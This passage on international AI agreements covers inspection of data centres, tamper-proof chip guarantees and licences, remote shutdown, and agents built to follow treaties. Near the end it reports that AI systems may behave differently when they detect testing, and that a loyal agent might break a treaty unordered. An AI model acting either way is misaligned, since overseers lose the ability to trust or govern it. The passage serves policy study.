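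Opening data centres to inspectors is also riskier than opening shipyards, because inspectors might copy the models inside. Even inspectors who saw only the building would learn about its layout and power supply. A government might also want to hide that its models are worse than its rivals believe. Another difficulty, described by Vaynman and Volpe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), is that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Many data centres could serve both, so inspectors would need to look beyond military bases.

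### Checks that reveal less

New kinds of check might ease this trade-off by confirming one narrow fact and revealing nothing else. Some chips already have a protected area that can run only code both sides have approved, while keeping each side's secrets from the other. A foreign government could use it to test a model without seeing the model's files. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

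They also describe a method that needs no access to code. Engineers would give a group of chips, 128 in their example, fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips must exchange to train a big model together. It would therefore block such training as well as help verify that none is happening, but only while someone watches the cables.

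Each side would have to trust the checking device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rivals design it together, or that each makes its own security processor and the device works only when both processors agree. Inspectors could then take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered devices. They would be more likely to miss smaller batches, so other tests would have to catch those.

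These verification methods protect a model's secrets better than they protect its data centre from attack. Some could report only a chip's general location, but a state that gathered its chips into a few monitored buildings would still reveal a small number of targets to its rivals.

### Chips that enforce agreed rules

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. This guarantee processor would monitor the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. Governments would configure how it responds to a breach.

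The simplest technical guarantee would only report whether a state was keeping to the agreed limits. A state could prove that a data centre had trained no model above an agreed size without revealing what it had trained. If the reports showed a violation, other governments would have to impose the penalty, perhaps by abandoning the limits too.

An operating licence would build a penalty into the hardware. Each chip would stop working unless it regularly received a signed permission, so other states could switch off a violator's chips by withholding permission. Unlike a trade sanction, this penalty would grow as AI became more important, because a state that relied more on its chips would lose more. The licence would also be easy to abuse. Baker and colleagues advise that using a verification device to enforce the rules should always require approval from several parties.

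A ruleset would be meant to make the breach impossible. The chip would block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size that had not passed safety tests, and its owner could not change the rules alone. Writing such rules is difficult because the danger often depends on how people use the result, which a chip cannot detect.

Aarne and Petrie think flexHEGs could help preserve a balance of power. The rules flexHEGs enforce might cap the computation that goes into each model, or its scores on tests of ability. They might also require a leading state to share access to a new model before using it, or give each group of states a veto over training runs that go beyond the existing frontier. States would rarely have to use this veto, but it would give lagging states something to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie compare the veto to a less explosive form of MAIM.

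The proposal applies Chadefaux's remedy of bargaining over power itself, and the locks would make a concession harder to take back than a promise. But a cap on computation would not stop the shift in power entirely, because a state with more chips could use its existing AI systems to find better training methods and get more from the same computation.

A leading state would prefer a more modest promise, for instance that its AI would not help it overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie call this a sovereignty guarantee. Verifying it might eventually require monitoring a country's entire research system. The lagging state might also be too weak to demand better terms by the time an unexpected technology threatened it, so it has reason to press for limits on the lead itself while it still has some leverage.

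### Changing the rules or replacing the chips

The rules would need updating as AI changed. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every member of a small group of approvers, probably the major powers, would have to sign any change. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, and chips that had not received a new set would lock. To stop one approver from gaining leverage over the others by refusing to sign new rules, a majority or some other fraction of the group could extend the old ones.

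This safeguard would not work well with only the United States and China as approvers. If one signature were enough for an extension, either country could keep an outdated limit in force indefinitely, as it could under MIRI's draft treaty. If both had to sign, either could lock all the chips by refusing. It would be easier to choose what fraction of approvers must sign if there were more of them, but a great power would probably not accept rules that others could change without its consent.

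Aarne and Petrie worry most about a failure that frees only one side. A state might find a flaw that let it unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, then veto any change to the rules. Fear of this could be enough to keep major powers from joining. They conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on locks, because a state that caught its rival cheating could drop its own limits at once. The prospect of losing the other side's restraint if caught would then deter cheating.

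A simplified version of their reasoning shows why the speed of the response matters. Suppose a state values the present balance at 100, winning an AI race at 150, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If breaking the agreement first gives it a 75 percent chance of winning, cheating has an expected value of 112.5 before counting the risk of catastrophe, so the state will cheat unless that risk is above 11 percent. If its rival's quick response cuts the chance of winning to 60 percent, the expected value falls to 90, and the state should comply even with no risk of catastrophe. But if winning is worth 300, a 60 percent chance gives an expected value of 180, and only a catastrophe risk above 44 percent would deter the state.

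Locked hardware would work better than the threat of penalties if a violation lasting a few hours could bring a decisive strategic advantage, because any penalty would come too late. Aarne and Petrie do not find such a quick gain plausible at present.

A state could also leave a system of locked chips by making unlocked ones. The chips it already had would stay locked, so leaving would take time and other states could respond. No country today can make the most advanced chips alone, and states could agree to keep it that way. But China is building up its own chip industry and may not accept permanent dependence. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers can support such a system is getting shorter and may end before the locks are ready.

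Koopmanschap and Barten propose complete shutdown if other controls fail. Because the chips would sit in a few monitored facilities, an operator could cut the power to each from a single point. This would work against a company whose government wanted it stopped, but a government that had decided to break the agreement could expel the inspectors and turn the power back on.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

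*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building the restriction into AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. A state's agents would follow its instructions except where these would break a named treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that might apply, interpret them, and estimate the chance that the action would breach the treaty. It would refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed.

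Scher and Thiergart suggested something similar in 2024. They thought it would probably be possible for the AI systems of that time with a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

The restriction would help most when both governments wanted to comply. An ordinary agent loyal to its government might break a treaty without orders, thinking this would help, and a rival could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach. *Treaty-Following AI* also raises the possibility that agents could deliver on promises to share the benefits of AI after one state had pulled far ahead. If they could, that state would not have to decide again at that point whether to keep its word.

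AI agents that follow a treaty would need a way to interpret it, because treaties leave many cases unclear. They could apply the general rules for interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which are based on the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, their context and the treaty's purpose. But more than one reading may be defensible. Each government would want its agents to choose the reading that favoured it, so different governments' agents might follow different readings of the same treaty.

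The parties could instead create a tribunal whose decisions all the agents would follow. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance as well as on real disputes. The South China Sea award had no effect on Chinese ships unless the Chinese government chose to obey it, but this tribunal's decisions would change what a state's agents did without a new order from its leaders, as long as the leaders left the agents connected to the tribunal.

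Today's AI systems cannot be relied on to follow treaties. In the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, judges who did not know that AI had written some of the arguments gave those arguments average to superior scores, but found their substantive legal analysis weak. AI systems can also describe the correct legal method without having used it, and may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. *Treaty-Following AI* calls current agents "too brittle" for direct use but predicts that more capable ones will make the idea workable.

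Other states would also have to confirm that a government was using the approved agents, that each new version kept the restriction, and that no hidden data centre was running unrestricted agents. The proposal would reduce the need to monitor what officials told their agents to do, but it would still require the same verification of chips and models as other agreements.

Replacing a model is much easier than replacing the chips it runs on. A government could load an unrestricted model onto the same computers, or give the forbidden task to people. Locked chips that ran only approved models would make swapping models harder. If an army depended on its approved agents for planning and supply, replacing them would also take time and might give rivals some warning. A state that had secretly prepared unrestricted replacements could switch much faster.
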